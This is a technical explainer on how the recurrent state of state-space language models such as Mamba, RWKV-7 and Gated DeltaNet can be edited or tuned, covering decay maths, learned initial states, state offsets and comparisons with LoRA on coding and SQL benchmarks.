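# Editing and steering the recurrent state of state-space language models

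## What a recurrent state is and how an edit travels through it

A recurrent language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. This memory, called the recurrent state, is a block of numbers in each recurrent layer that the layer updates at every token. State-space models such as Mamba work this way, and their relatives RWKV, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear do so in whole or in part. Transformers, the more common design, instead store an entry for every past token, so their memory grows with the length of the text.

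A purely recurrent model stores everything it retains from a long conversation in a fixed-size state, such as the user's name, an incorrect date, or an instruction from a web page. Anyone with access to the state can therefore change what the model retains while it is running, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly in recent preprints, some by a single author, and on small models or synthetic records. The open question is whether such an edit can correct one item without changing the rest of the memory.

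### The recurrence

The older kind of recurrent network has a vector for its state. At each step it multiplies the old vector by one trained matrix, adds the new input multiplied by another, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, get from there to the current models by dropping the non-linear function, letting the matrices depend on the current input, and letting the state be a table instead of a vector. With all of that in place, a layer does this at token $t$:

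$$S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + b_t, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The state $S_t$ has one row for each value dimension and one column for each key dimension. From the current token, the layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The key acts as the address where the layer stores the value, and the query acts as the address it reads to produce its output $o_t$. $A_t$ determines what happens to the old contents, and $b_t$ is the new write.

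In the simplest version, $A_t$ is the identity matrix, so nothing fades, and $b_t = v_t k_t^\top$, a table made by multiplying every entry of the value by every entry of the key. If a layer writes $v$ under a key $k$ of length 1 and later queries with $k$, the read returns $v(k^\top k) = v$. A query at right angles to $k$ returns nothing from that entry, and a query in between returns a fraction of $v$. A state that maps keys to values in this way is called a matrix state. Irie and Gershman point out that a transformer's attention becomes exactly this table if the softmax, the function that sharpens attention scores, is removed, because the sum over past tokens can then be stored as a single matrix.

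The table has limited capacity because the number of key-value pairs with mutually perpendicular keys cannot exceed the dimension of the key (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024, *Gated Delta Networks*). Past that number, entries overlap, and a read returns a blend of them. An edit at one key therefore also slightly changes every entry whose key points partly in the same direction.

Neither $A_t$ nor $b_t$ depends on $S_{t-1}$. Designers chose this so the models could train in parallel across a text. The gates in older networks did depend on the previous state, so they had to be computed token by token. This independence also makes it possible to calculate exactly what a change to the state becomes at later tokens.

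### What the five designs put into the formula

The models differ in how they define $A_t$ and $b_t$. The table uses one notation for all of them, with column vectors and with values in the rows of $S$.

| Layer | $A_t$, applied to the old state | $b_t$, the new write |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba (Mamba-1) | a separate factor $\exp(-w_{t,i}\lambda_{ij})$ for each entry in row $i$, column $j$ | $(w_t \odot v_t)\,k_t^\top$ |
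| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_t I$ | $v_t k_t^\top$ |
| RWKV-7 | $\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t (a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t)^\top$ | $v_t \tilde k_t^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | the Mamba-2 write, $v_t k_t^\top$, scaled by a gate $\beta_t$ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $D_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | the same as in Gated DeltaNet |

($\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{diag}(w_t)$ is a matrix with $w_t$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.)

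Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the first of these designs in *Mamba* (2023). Its rates $\lambda_{ij}$ are fixed after training, but the step size $w_t$ depends on the token, so the current token can change how fast a whole row fades. Strictly, each row has its own diagonal matrix instead of sharing a single $A_t$. The formula holds for each row, and everything below still applies.

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) simplified this to a single number. Each Mamba-2 layer runs several such tables side by side, called heads. One decay gate $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a head's entire table. The core layer became two to eight times faster, but according to Yang and colleagues, the model can't drop one association without shrinking all the others in the table by the same factor.

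Gated DeltaNet keeps the decay gate and adds a write gate $\beta_t$. Its update follows the delta rule, which removes part of the value the state already returns for the current key, then writes the new value there. When $\alpha_t$ is near 1, only the entry at the current key changes, and when it is near 0, the layer erases what the state held before. Irie and Gershman also list a variant that reads the old value before decay instead of after, which turns $A_t$ into $\alpha_t I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$. The two versions are nearly interchangeable in ordinary use, but an exact edit has to be computed with the matrix that the model's code uses.

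Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), replaces the single decay gate with one gate per key dimension, the diagonal matrix $D_t$. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes the update with values in rows, as above, and notes that it reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all the entries of $D_t$ are equal. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) write the same update with keys in rows, which puts the factors on the left of $S$ in the opposite order. They extend the update by splitting $\beta_t$ into an erase gate over the key dimensions and a write gate over the value dimensions, on the grounds that how much to remove and how much to add are separate decisions.

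RWKV-7 has the least constrained update of the five (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*). It uses a vector of decays $w_t$, a vector $a_t$ that sets how much to remove in each key dimension, and separate keys for removal ($\hat\kappa_t$) and writing ($\tilde k_t$), so a single token can clear one address and write to another.

Recurrent states are modest in size. RWKV-7 keeps a 64 × 64 table per head. The smallest model that Peng and colleagues tested on recall had two layers and 8,192 state numbers. It recovered about 73% of 256 key-value pairs from a sequence of 2,048 tokens, and a model with twice the state recovered about 95%. They estimated that the smaller state held a little over half a bit per number. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, has 32 heads with a 128 × 128 table each, or 524,288 numbers in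 total, and this size doesn't grow with the sequence. An attention head with keys and values of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so its storage exceeds the size of one such table after 64 tokens.

### What the state is not

Besides its recurrent state, a running model holds several other kinds of numbers, and an edit to one of them behaves quite differently from an edit to the state.

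The trained weights are the same for every user and every text. They produce the keys, values, queries and gates, and the state is the accumulated result on one particular text. $S_t$ multiplies the query just as a weight matrix multiplies its input, which is why Irie and Gershman call the state "fast weights" and the trained parameters slow ones. In practice, the weights last across conversations, while the next conversation starts from zero if the state is discarded.

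The residual stream is the current token's vector, which passes up through the layers as each adds its output. The model does not carry it over to the next token. Changing it at one token still affects later tokens, because the layers above compute their keys, values and gates from the changed vector and write the result into their states.

Mamba and Gated DeltaNet layers have a short convolution between the residual stream and the state. It mixes the current token with the few before it, typically four tokens in all. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) says this convolution gives Mamba-2 a local memory, distinct from the state. RWKV-7 does something similar on a smaller scale by blending each token's vector with the previous one. A program that runs such a model has to store these recent vectors in a small buffer alongside the state. Because of this mixing, a token's content enters its own write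 $b_t$ and the next few, so some of it still reaches the state if an edit cancels only one write.

Finally, many current models are hybrids that mix recurrent layers with attention layers, which keep their own cache of past tokens. Hybrids are used to improve recall. On six retrieval tasks, Yang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 30.6% for a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, 37.0% for a comparable transformer, and 39.0% and 40.1% for two hybrids. In a hybrid, an edit to the recurrent state leaves the attention cache untouched, so the model may still read the old information from the cache.

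### Editing the weights instead

Researchers edited weights before anyone edited states. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to Mamba-2.8b. Bau had developed the method for transformers with Kevin Meng and two other colleagues in 2022. ROME treats a weight matrix as a table from keys to values, much like a matrix state. To make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", it takes the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject as the key. It then searches by gradient descent for an output vector that produces the wanted answer, penalising changes to unrelated answers, and adds a rank-one matrix (a column times a row) that maps the key to roughly that output.

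An edit could go into any of three weight matrices in a Mamba layer. $W_a$ feeds the convolution and the state, $W_g$ feeds a gate that bypasses both, and $W_o$ maps the layer's result back into the residual stream, after the layer has read its state. Sharma and colleagues tried each matrix in every layer on 2,000 counterfactual statements. They scored each edit on whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether that held under rewording, and whether neighbouring facts stayed unchanged. The first criterion is a fairly weak test of whether an edit was effective, since a third answer could still be more probable than both. Edits to any of the three matrices worked across a range of early and middle layers. $W_o$ gave the best overall score, though its score dropped after about layer 43, and Sharma and colleagues call $W_g$ unpredictable after layer 30.

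Adding a matrix to the weights affects every later prompt from every user until someone subtracts it, and the effect does not weaken as the text gets longer. An edit to the state affects only one text, so nobody has to undo it before the next conversation, but its effect has to last through everything the model reads afterwards.

In a transformer, one can cut the flow of information from one chosen token to another. In the same study, Sharma and colleagues could not do this cleanly in Mamba, because a non-linear function sits between the convolution and the state, so they blocked what a token passed on to all later tokens. Doing this to the words that specify the relation ("is the President of") in the early-middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to half. So even when a fact is stored in the weights, the model relies on its recurrent path to carry information about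 the question to the position where it produces the answer.

### How an edit moves through later tokens

Suppose someone adds a table $E$ to the state right after token $\tau$, so that the layer holds $S_\tau + E$. At the next token it computes

$$(S_\tau + E)A_{\tau+1} + b_{\tau+1} = S_{\tau+1} + E A_{\tau+1}$$

The write $b_{\tau+1}$ is the same with and without the edit, so it drops out of the difference. Repeating the step up to token $t$ gives

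$$\Delta_t = E\,A_{\tau+1}A_{\tau+2}\cdots A_t$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the edited state and the unedited one. Each later $A$ multiplies the edit once, and nothing else happens to it. The same product follows every ordinary write, as the unrolled formulas in Yang and colleagues and in Peng and colleagues make explicit, so an edit ages exactly like something the model read at token $\tau$. The layer's read changes by $\Delta_t q_t$. An edit can therefore sit in the state for a long time with no visible effect, until a query comes along that points in its direction.

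The calculation assumes that the later $A$ and $b$ do not change. If the edit is to a single layer and the following text is fixed, this holds exactly in that layer, because its keys, values and gates depend on input from the layers below, which the edit does not reach. It does not hold in the layers above, which receive different input and so write different things into their own states (this secondary change is called forcing). Once the model generates its own continuation, the edit can also change a word, which changes the input to every layer.

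Mamba-2 is the easiest case because each $A$ is a single number. With a decay factor of 0.9 per token, an edit of size 1 shrinks to a little under half after seven tokens and to $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ after 50. With a factor of 0.99, 0.61 remains after 50 tokens, and keeping half of an edit for 1,000 tokens requires a factor of about 0.9993. In a real model the decay factor depends on the text, so the same edit can last through one document and vanish at a paragraph break in another.

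Yang and colleagues tested how well 1.3-billion-parameter models retain information over a few thousand tokens by hiding a pass-key in repetitive filler text and asking for it at the end. Mamba-2 found it 98.8% of the time in 2,000 tokens, 65.4% in 4,000 and 30.4% in 8,000. In 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule but has no decay gate, still found it 98.8% of the time, and Gated DeltaNet 91.8%. They attribute Mamba-2's decline to its decaying old information too fast. If they are right, an edit placed where the pass-key was would have faded too. Removing decay does not always preserve information, though. When they hid a long random identifier in real essays instead, DeltaNet found it only 22.4% of the time at 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet 27.6% and Mamba-2 4.6%, because such text contains far more to store and the stored entries overlap.

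With the delta rule, the fate of an edit depends on its direction as well as its age. Let the edit be a value $u$ stored under a key $c$ of length 1, so $E = u c^\top$. One Gated DeltaNet step with key $k$ turns it into

$$E A = \alpha\, u\,\bigl(c - \beta (c^\top k)\,k\bigr)^\top$$

If $k$ is perpendicular to $c$, only the decay $\alpha$ changes the edit. If $k$ equals $c$, the step multiplies the edit by $\alpha(1-\beta)$, so a write gate of 1 removes it completely, which is desirable if the model has just read a newer value for the same key. For any $k$ in between, the step removes part of the edit and tilts the rest, so the edit responds to slightly different queries from the ones it was made for.

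Kimi Delta Attention can change an edit's direction even without a matching key, because key dimensions can decay at different rates. If an edit lies half in a key dimension that decays at 0.99 and half in one that decays at 0.9, then after 50 tokens about 0.6 of the first half is left and almost nothing of the second. RWKV-7 can even reverse an edit. If every decay in $w_t$ is 0.6 and every entry of $a_t$ is 0.9 at some token, the update multiplies the old contents along the removal key by 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Peng and colleagues designed the layer so that its eigenvalues stay between −1 and 1, which prevents any direction from growing. They allowed only part of the negative range in their released models because training became unstable otherwise, but a steering edit to RWKV-7's state may still change sign.

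### Where one can write

There are a few places to intervene in the recurrence. For each, the formula above gives the gap that remains at a later token $t$, as long as the later inputs stay fixed.

| Place | Change | Gap at token $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | start from $S_0 = C$ instead of zero | $C A_1 \cdots A_t$ |
| At every step | read $(S_t + C)q_t$ instead of $S_t q_t$ | $C$ |
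| At one token $\tau$ | write $b'_\tau$ instead of $b_\tau$ | $(b'_\tau - b_\tau)A_{\tau+1}\cdots A_t$ |
| The whole state at $\tau$ | put in a saved state $S^*$ | $(S^* - S_\tau)A_{\tau+1}\cdots A_t$ |
| Something already stored | subtract $R$ at $\tau$ | $-R A_{\tau+1}\cdots A_t$ |

Only the constant added at each read avoids being multiplied by later $A$ matrices, because it never enters the recurrence. If 1 is added at every read, the shift stays at 1 however long the edit continues. Adding 1 to the state itself at every token, with a decay of 0.9, produces a shift that grows towards $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so a strength that seemed harmless for a single token may be far too large by the thirtieth.

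For subtraction, $R$ has to be the record as the state holds it now, because what the model wrote when it read the record will have changed a hundred tokens later. Replacing the state with a saved one avoids that problem but discards whatever the model has read since the save. A January 2026 preprint reports that ordinary input text can also overwrite much of a Mamba model's state, with no access to the state.

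## Learned initial states and constant offsets

A recurrent layer normally starts each text with a state full of zeros. Initial-state tuning replaces the zeros with trained numbers. A developer freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the starting state of each recurrent layer by gradient descent until the model does better on a set of example texts. The model then starts every text from the trained state and otherwise runs as before.

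Like any other early edit, a starting table $C$ has become $C A_1 \cdots A_t$ after $t$ tokens. During training, the error signal used to update $C$ passes backwards through the same product within a layer. So in a layer that forgets quickly, $C$ has little effect on late tokens, and prediction errors on those tokens change it little.

RWKV's developers offer state tuning as a routine way to customise a model. According to their *State Tuning Tutorial*, tuning a 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model takes 8.2 GB of graphics memory, or 4.7 GB with the weights compressed to four bits. They recommend an unusually high learning rate, falling from 0.01 to 0.0001, whereas they cap other kinds of fine-tuning at 0.0001. They also advise keeping the training texts as short as possible, starting at about 512 tokens. They don't explain either choice, but both make sense. The learned state starts training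 at zero, so it has to grow quickly to have any effect. Its influence fades as the layer reads, so it has the most effect near the beginning of a text.

The result is a small file that a user loads alongside the unchanged model. It works only with the exact model that produced it. The tutorial's example is a state trained on short texts full of emojis. The RWKV developers call the method "equivalent to the most thorough prompt tuning" (prompt tuning trains a few artificial input vectors in place of a written prompt) and suggest that it could also be used for alignment, but they give no measurements.

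### The S₀ tuning algorithm

*S₀ Tuning* (Young, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. The main model was Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid with 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. Its recurrent states contain 12.6 million numbers in total, equal to 0.3% of the model's parameter count. The main test was HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. Young trained on the first 80 problems and scored the model on the other 84.

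The procedure goes as follows.

1. Ask the unmodified model to solve the training problems, run its programs, and keep at most one passing program per problem. This left about 48 solutions.
2. For each recurrent layer $\ell$, create a table $C^{(\ell)}$ of the same shape as the layer's state and fill it with zeros.
3. Start each layer from $sC^{(\ell)}$, where $s$ is a fixed scale, and let the model read a problem and its correct solution.
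4. Compute the loss below, and move every $C^{(\ell)}$ a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 20 updates are done, then save the tables.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}\bigl(y_i,\, f(x_i;\, sC)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\bigl\|C^{(\ell)}\bigr\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is a problem, $y_i$ its solution, and $f$ the model with its weights frozen. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the tokens of the solution a high probability. The tokens of the problem itself don't count towards it. The second term, with $\lambda = 0.0005$, penalises large entries.

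The scale $s$ is 0.07 for Qwen3.5. On the page of the accompanying software package, Young writes that it is meant to prevent "distribution shift", that is, to keep the model close to the conditions of its original training. The changes are tiny. Young used Adam, an optimiser that moves each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 20 steps at 0.001 can move an entry about 0.02 away from zero, or 0.0014 after scaling. But each layer has over half a million such entries, and their effects can all add up in a useful direction.

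The penalty applies to $C$ and not to $sC$, so the scale also affects how strict the penalty is. In terms of the state that the layer actually receives, the penalty is $\lambda/s^2$, which is about 86 times stronger at a scale of 0.07 than at 0.65, the value Young chose for a second model. (Young's printed pseudocode also multiplies the stored table by the scale at every step, which would shrink it again and again. The loss formula scales only the copy that the model reads.)

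Training took about three minutes on one GPU and produced a 48 MB file. The trained state adds no overhead at run time, because the layer starts from it at the first token and then updates as usual. One copy of the model could serve many users, with each conversation starting from a different file.

### Results against LoRA

With greedy decoding, Qwen3.5-4B solved 48.8% of the 84 held-out problems without tuning and 72.2% with the learned state (pass@1). The mean gain over ten random seeds was 23.6 percentage points (standard deviation 1.7), or about 20 more problems.

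The usual alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared width is called the rank. Young trained LoRA on the same solutions at three ranks, again with ten seeds each.

| Method on Qwen3.5-4B | Numbers trained | Change in greedy pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
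| LoRA, rank 24 | 4.7 million | +12.7 ± 5.1 points |
| LoRA, rank 48 | 9.4 million | +2.1 ± 17.0 points |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 12.6 million | −15.5 ± 18.9 points |
| Learned initial state | 12.6 million | +23.6 ± 1.7 points |

The learned state beat the best LoRA run by 10.8 points (p = 0.000056). Young attributes the poor results at higher ranks to overfitting on the 48 examples. That may be right, but a learning rate too high for the larger matrices could also have caused them. The higher ranks used the same learning rate and number of steps as rank 24, and one rank-48 run ended at 4.8% accuracy.

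A more serious problem with the comparison is that some or all of the learned state's lead on Qwen3.5 may come from where LoRA was placed. On that model, Young applied LoRA only to the 8 attention layers, not the 24 recurrent layers. On the second model, Falcon-H1-7B, every layer runs attention and Mamba-2 heads side by side, and LoRA corrected the inputs to both. There, the learned state raised the score from 40.5% to 71.8% ± 1.3, and LoRA raised it to 71.4% ± 2.4, over three seeds each. Young calls the two indistinguishable at this sample size. Nobody has tested LoRA on Qwen3.5's recurrent layers, which would settle whether placement explains the lead.

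Falcon-H1 also needed a much larger scale. At 0.07 it gained only 8.3 points, between 0.60 and 0.70 it reached 71.8%, and at 2.0 it did worse than with no tuning. Young attributes the roughly tenfold difference between the models to how fast their layers forget, but says the experiments don't isolate the cause. The change in the penalty's strength could also explain it. The best score in the sweep matches the one in the final comparison, which suggests that Young picked the scale on the same 84 problems. The LoRA figures had a similar advantage, since they are the best of four settings.

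The gain also depends on model size. Qwen3.5-0.8B improved by 2.6 ± 3.7 points, which could be chance, the 2B model by 19.0, and the 9B model by 44.0, from 32.1% to 76.1%. Young had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which hurt the 9B model so much that it started out below the 4B one. Part of the 9B model's gain is probably the recovery of an ability that the test conditions had suppressed.

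Outside programming the gains were smaller. Qwen3.5-4B went from 51.4% to 56.2% on MATH-500, which has competition mathematics problems (8 seeds), and from 85.3% to 88.1% on GSM8K, which has school-level word problems (10 seeds). On Spider, which asks for SQL database queries, it stayed at about 72% at all five scales Young tried, with one seed. The paper describes the mathematics gains as "cross-domain transfer", which suggests that a state trained on programs helped with mathematics. But Young's package page mentions 20 optimisation steps "per task", which suggests a new state for each benchmark. The first reading would be more surprising, since the state would then have to contain something useful for problem-solving in general.

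### Removing the decay with a constant offset

*State-offset Tuning* (Kang, Galim et al., 2025) avoids the decay of a learned initial state by adding the trained table to the state each time the layer reads it, without ever putting it into the recurrence. The paper uses Mamba, where each channel has a row of 16 state numbers. It also tests a version with fewer parameters, which adds a trained vector $c$ to the layer's output instead of changing the state.

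| Method | Output at token $t$ | Numbers trained | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $S_t q_t + C A_1 \cdots A_t\, q_t$ | one per state entry | none |
| State offset | $S_t q_t + C q_t$ | one per state entry | one addition to the state before the read |
| Output offset | $S_t q_t + c$ | one per channel | one addition to the output |

Here $S_t$ is the state of the untuned layer. The state offset's contribution still depends on the current token, through the query $q_t$, while the output offset is the same for every token. In Mamba-1.4B, the number of trained parameters is 0.23% of the model's weight count for each of the first two methods and 0.01% for the output offset. Mamba-2 has larger states, and the first two methods train 1.84% at 1.3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues reduced this to 0.35% by writing the offset as a product of two thin matrices, as LoRA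 does.

Kang and colleagues arrived at the same formula by a second route. In a transformer, trained artificial tokens work about equally well at the start or the end of the text, but in a recurrent model the effect of tokens at the start gradually fades. One could keep moving an artificial token so that it always comes last, but if it became the current token, its query would replace the real token's, and the read would no longer depend on the text. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the artificial token as the next one and cancel the decay that it would cause. The layer then reads $(S_t + b A^{-1})q_t$, where $A$ and $b$ are the artificial token's decay matrix and write. That token never changes, so $b A^{-1}$ is a constant that one can train directly as $C$.

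Unlike Young, Kang and colleagues trained on complete datasets, such as the 6,918 examples in Spider. They ran each experiment once, so small differences don't mean much. On Spider with Mamba-1.4B, a learned initial state scored 51.8%, the output offset 53.0% and the state offset 57.4%. With Mamba-2.8B, the scores were 59.7%, 63.1% and 65.0%. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the smallest Mamba averaged 77.4 with an initial state and 78.5 with a state offset.

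These differences are consistent with fading. The gap is about one point on GLUE, where most inputs are short, and five to six points on Spider, where each input describes the whole database and can be up to 1,412 tokens long. Young may also have seen no gain on Spider because the prompts were long enough for most of the state to fade before the answer began. Young's own explanation is that SQL queries all begin in much the same way, so the state has little to influence at the start of the answer.

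Young also tested the per-step offset on Qwen3.5-4B in a separate set of ten paired runs. The offset gained 27.1 ± 3.6 points and the initial state gained 23.5 ± 4.0, so the initial state achieved 87% of the offset's gain with no extra computation per token. These runs also weaken the main experiment's claim that the learned state varied about a third as much between seeds as LoRA did (1.7 points against 5.1), because the learned state's spread here was 4.0 points.

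An offset adds little to the arithmetic a layer already does, but it must be applied at every token. In training with Mamba-2.8B, Kang and colleagues measured 31.5 GB of memory and 1.13 seconds per batch for a state offset, compared with 37.8 GB and 1.33 seconds for LoRA, even though the LoRA run had fewer trainable parameters.

An offset is also easier to undo. It never enters the recurrence, so a developer can turn it off mid-conversation and the layer's next read will be free of it. Its effects remain in the layers above, through forcing, and in any text the model produced while the offset was on. A learned initial state can't be removed this way, because by then it has mixed with everything the layer has processed.

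### Prefix tuning and earlier work on Mamba

Young tested whether the gains depend on a recurrent state by running a control on Qwen2.5-3B, a pure transformer. The closest equivalent to a learned initial state in a transformer is prefix tuning, which trains vectors that each attention layer treats as if they came before the text. Prefix tuning lowered the score by 13.9 points on average, and the score fell in all nine runs (three learning rates with three seeds each). Young takes this as evidence that recurrence plays a key role.

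That control changes the model, its size and the training method at once. Earlier work on Mamba suggests that the training method alone could be to blame. Galim, Kang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* that training a recurrent layer's initial state can reproduce the effect of any prefix, because the layer keeps only the state that the prefix's artificial tokens produce. A prefix can reproduce every initial state only if it has at least as many tokens as each channel has state numbers, and if the decay rates within a channel all differ. Their proof is for S4, an older layer whose decay rates do not depend on the text.

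On Spider with Mamba-1.4B, a 64-token prefix scored 39.7%, against 51.8% for a learned initial state. By analogy with S4, 64 tokens should be long enough to produce such a state, since Mamba has 16 state numbers per channel. Training the prefix did not find a good starting state, although one existed. Prefix tuning may have failed on Young's transformer for a similar reason, in which case that failure would be weak evidence about recurrence.

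On GLUE, Galim and colleagues measured an average of 68.6 for prefix tuning, 76.8 for a learned initial state, and 80.5 for LoRA on the layers' input and output projections. The prefix score is unfair because they used only one artificial token, which can reach very few of the possible states. LoRA's lead over the learned initial state is more informative, and it held on six of the seven tasks, with a tie on the seventh. They concluded that LoRA works better than the alternatives on state-space models, and that it works best on the input and output projections rather than on the weights that control the state.

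The state offset's reported advantage over LoRA depends on where LoRA is applied. Kang and colleagues report 57.4% for the offset and 56.3% for LoRA on Spider, but they applied LoRA only inside the state-space module. Galim and colleagues got 61.8% from the same model by applying LoRA to the output projection.

### Is a diagonal state too small?

Young's results on Qwen3.5 are the opposite of the earlier ones on Mamba-1. To explain this, Young proposes that initial-state tuning can compete with LoRA only when the amount a state can express is above a threshold. In Mamba-1, each channel has 16 state numbers that evolve independently (a diagonal state). In Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, the state is a full matrix, which can represent relationships between features.

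The distinction between diagonal and matrix states doesn't quite fit the update formulas, because Mamba-2's single decay gate, like Mamba-1's update, doesn't mix the entries of the state table. The two models differ here mostly in the number of columns, so any threshold would have to be one of size. The learned initial state has roughly 3 million numbers for Mamba-1.4B and about 24 million for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2.

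Young's data don't show that tuning more state numbers gives a larger gain. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B both have recurrent states of 4.7 million numbers, but the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 19.0. Young also tuned the state of only the first 8 recurrent layers of the 4B model, or 4.2 million numbers. This gained 23.8 points, slightly more than the 22.6 points from tuning all 24 layers with the same seed, and more than the less capable 2B model gained with 4.7 million numbers.

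On Mamba-1, the main weakness of a learned initial state seems to be that it fades, and the offsets are even better evidence of this. A state offset has exactly as many trained numbers as a learned initial state and sits in the same 16 columns, so it should also have failed if the diagonal state were too small to hold useful information about a task. Instead, it scored 5.6 points higher on Spider, and even the output offset, with a sixteenth of the numbers, scored 1.2 points higher.

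The closest thing to a direct test comes from Kang and colleagues, who also tuned Mamba-2, and Galim and colleagues, who applied LoRA to different parts of the same model. The scores are for Spider.

| Method | Mamba-1, 1.4B | Mamba-2, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| State offset | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| LoRA inside the state-space module | 56.3% | 45.4% (Kang and colleagues), 54.1% (Galim and colleagues) |
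| LoRA on projections, depending on which | 46.3% to 61.8% | 50.4% to 57.9% |
| LoRA on all layers | 56.4% | 64.5% |

In Kang and colleagues' results alone, the order reverses as Young's threshold would predict, with the initial state 4.5 points behind LoRA on Mamba-1 and 8.9 ahead on Mamba-2. But the initial state itself improved by only 2.5 points, and most of the reversal came from LoRA doing much worse on Mamba-2. Galim and colleagues used a lower rank on the same module and dataset and got 54.1% from LoRA, which ties the initial state. Their LoRA on all layers was 10 points ahead of the initial state. The two LoRA runs on the same module of the same model differ by 8.7 points, which shows how much a single result can depend on the run's settings.

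Results on other datasets give the claim little support. On SAMSum, a chat summarisation dataset, a learned initial state in Mamba-2 did slightly better than LoRA inside the module, with a ROUGE-1 score (word overlap) of 50.4 against 49.7. On DART, which tests turning structured data into sentences, it did clearly worse than LoRA in the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, with a BLEU score (phrase overlap) of 37.2 against 49.6. It also scored lower than the diagonal state of the Mamba-1 model of the same size, which reached 46.2. If a larger state were all that mattered, Mamba-2 should have scored higher than Mamba-1.

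The amount of data may explain the disagreement more simply. Young trained on 48 solutions, while the other two groups trained on thousands of examples per task. With very little data, a method that can make only small, fading changes may hold up better than one that rewrites weights, whatever the shape of the state. Young's experiments with training set size point in this direction. Ten solutions were enough for a gain of 25.4 ± 6.8 points, and the mean gain was 22.6 points at both 25 and 50. The obvious next experiment is to train Mamba-1 and Gated DeltaNet on the same small dataset, which nobody seems to have done.

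### What a learned state holds

When a state is trained on examples, nothing labels what each part of it stores. Training changes whichever entries lower the loss, across all heads and layers, and the penalty on large entries favours many small changes over a few big ones. In principle, a matrix state could hold a single fact as a value stored under one key, and training on texts that depend on the fact could put it there. None of these experiments tested this.

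Young's experiment is unlikely to have taught the model new facts, because the training solutions came from the model itself. On the package page, Young describes the learned state as a bias towards solutions the model could already produce, and cites the result on Spider as support. The programming results suggest that this bias is rather strong. Over three seeds, the untuned model found a correct program within ten random attempts for 69.4% of the problems, compared with 88.5% with the learned state. The state therefore made some solutions common that had been too rare to appear in ten attempts. LoRA reached 66.7%, slightly below the untuned model, although it had improved first attempts.

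The effect seems to start at the beginning of the answer. In one run, 27 problems went from failing to passing, and in 23 of them the new answer differed from the old one at the first character. Young also compared the model's next-token predictions with and without the learned state as it read the prompt. The difference, measured by a ratio based on KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are), had dropped to 0.03% by the last token of the prompt.

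These two findings are hard to reconcile, because the prediction after the last prompt token determines the first token of the answer. Young suggests that a slight bias survives and is just large enough to change which token ranks first. That would require the top tokens to be nearly tied in most of the 23 cases. Alternatively, the effect may have been larger on those problems than on the prompts that produced the 0.03% figure.

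Young gives the positions of the first differences but not the characters, which would be useful to know. A change in the first character often reflects a change in format, such as whether the answer opens with code or with an explanation. HumanEval executes the model's output, so a model that can solve a problem can still fail if it formats the answer wrongly. A learned format would explain why 48 examples are enough, why the gain was largest in the 9B model, which did badly without its usual reasoning, and why the mathematics benchmarks moved less. It would not easily explain the rise in success within ten attempts, unless the untuned model got the format wrong almost every time on some problems.

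Other uses of the method are also closer to style than to facts. Besides the emoji example from RWKV, Young cites Lina-Speech, a speech model whose developers trained initial states to copy a person's voice. Young also cites Christian Zhou-Zheng and Philippe Pasquier, who worked on an RWKV model that fills gaps in music. They found that state tuning was competitive with LoRA at low ranks but varied more between seeds, the reverse of what Young saw on Qwen3.5.

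Young tested whether the recurrent state carries information about the task by training a simple classifier to predict, from the state at the end of the prompt, whether the model's program would be correct. The classifier ranked a correct case above an incorrect one 93% of the time, compared with 90% for a classifier that used the residual stream. Both figures come from the best layer for each classifier, and Young treats the small difference as descriptive only. The result also concerns what the state holds after the model has read a problem, not what the training put into it.

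A learned state is therefore poorly suited to correcting a single item. A developer who finds that it has picked up something unwanted can't delete only that part, and has to either retrain the state on different examples or discard it entirely. The state also has to be set before the first token, so applying it halfway through a conversation means reprocessing the text from the start. Experiments so far cover single questions, not long conversations, so it is unclear how much of a tuned state remains after thousands of tokens, or whether it makes the model worse at remembering what the user has told it.

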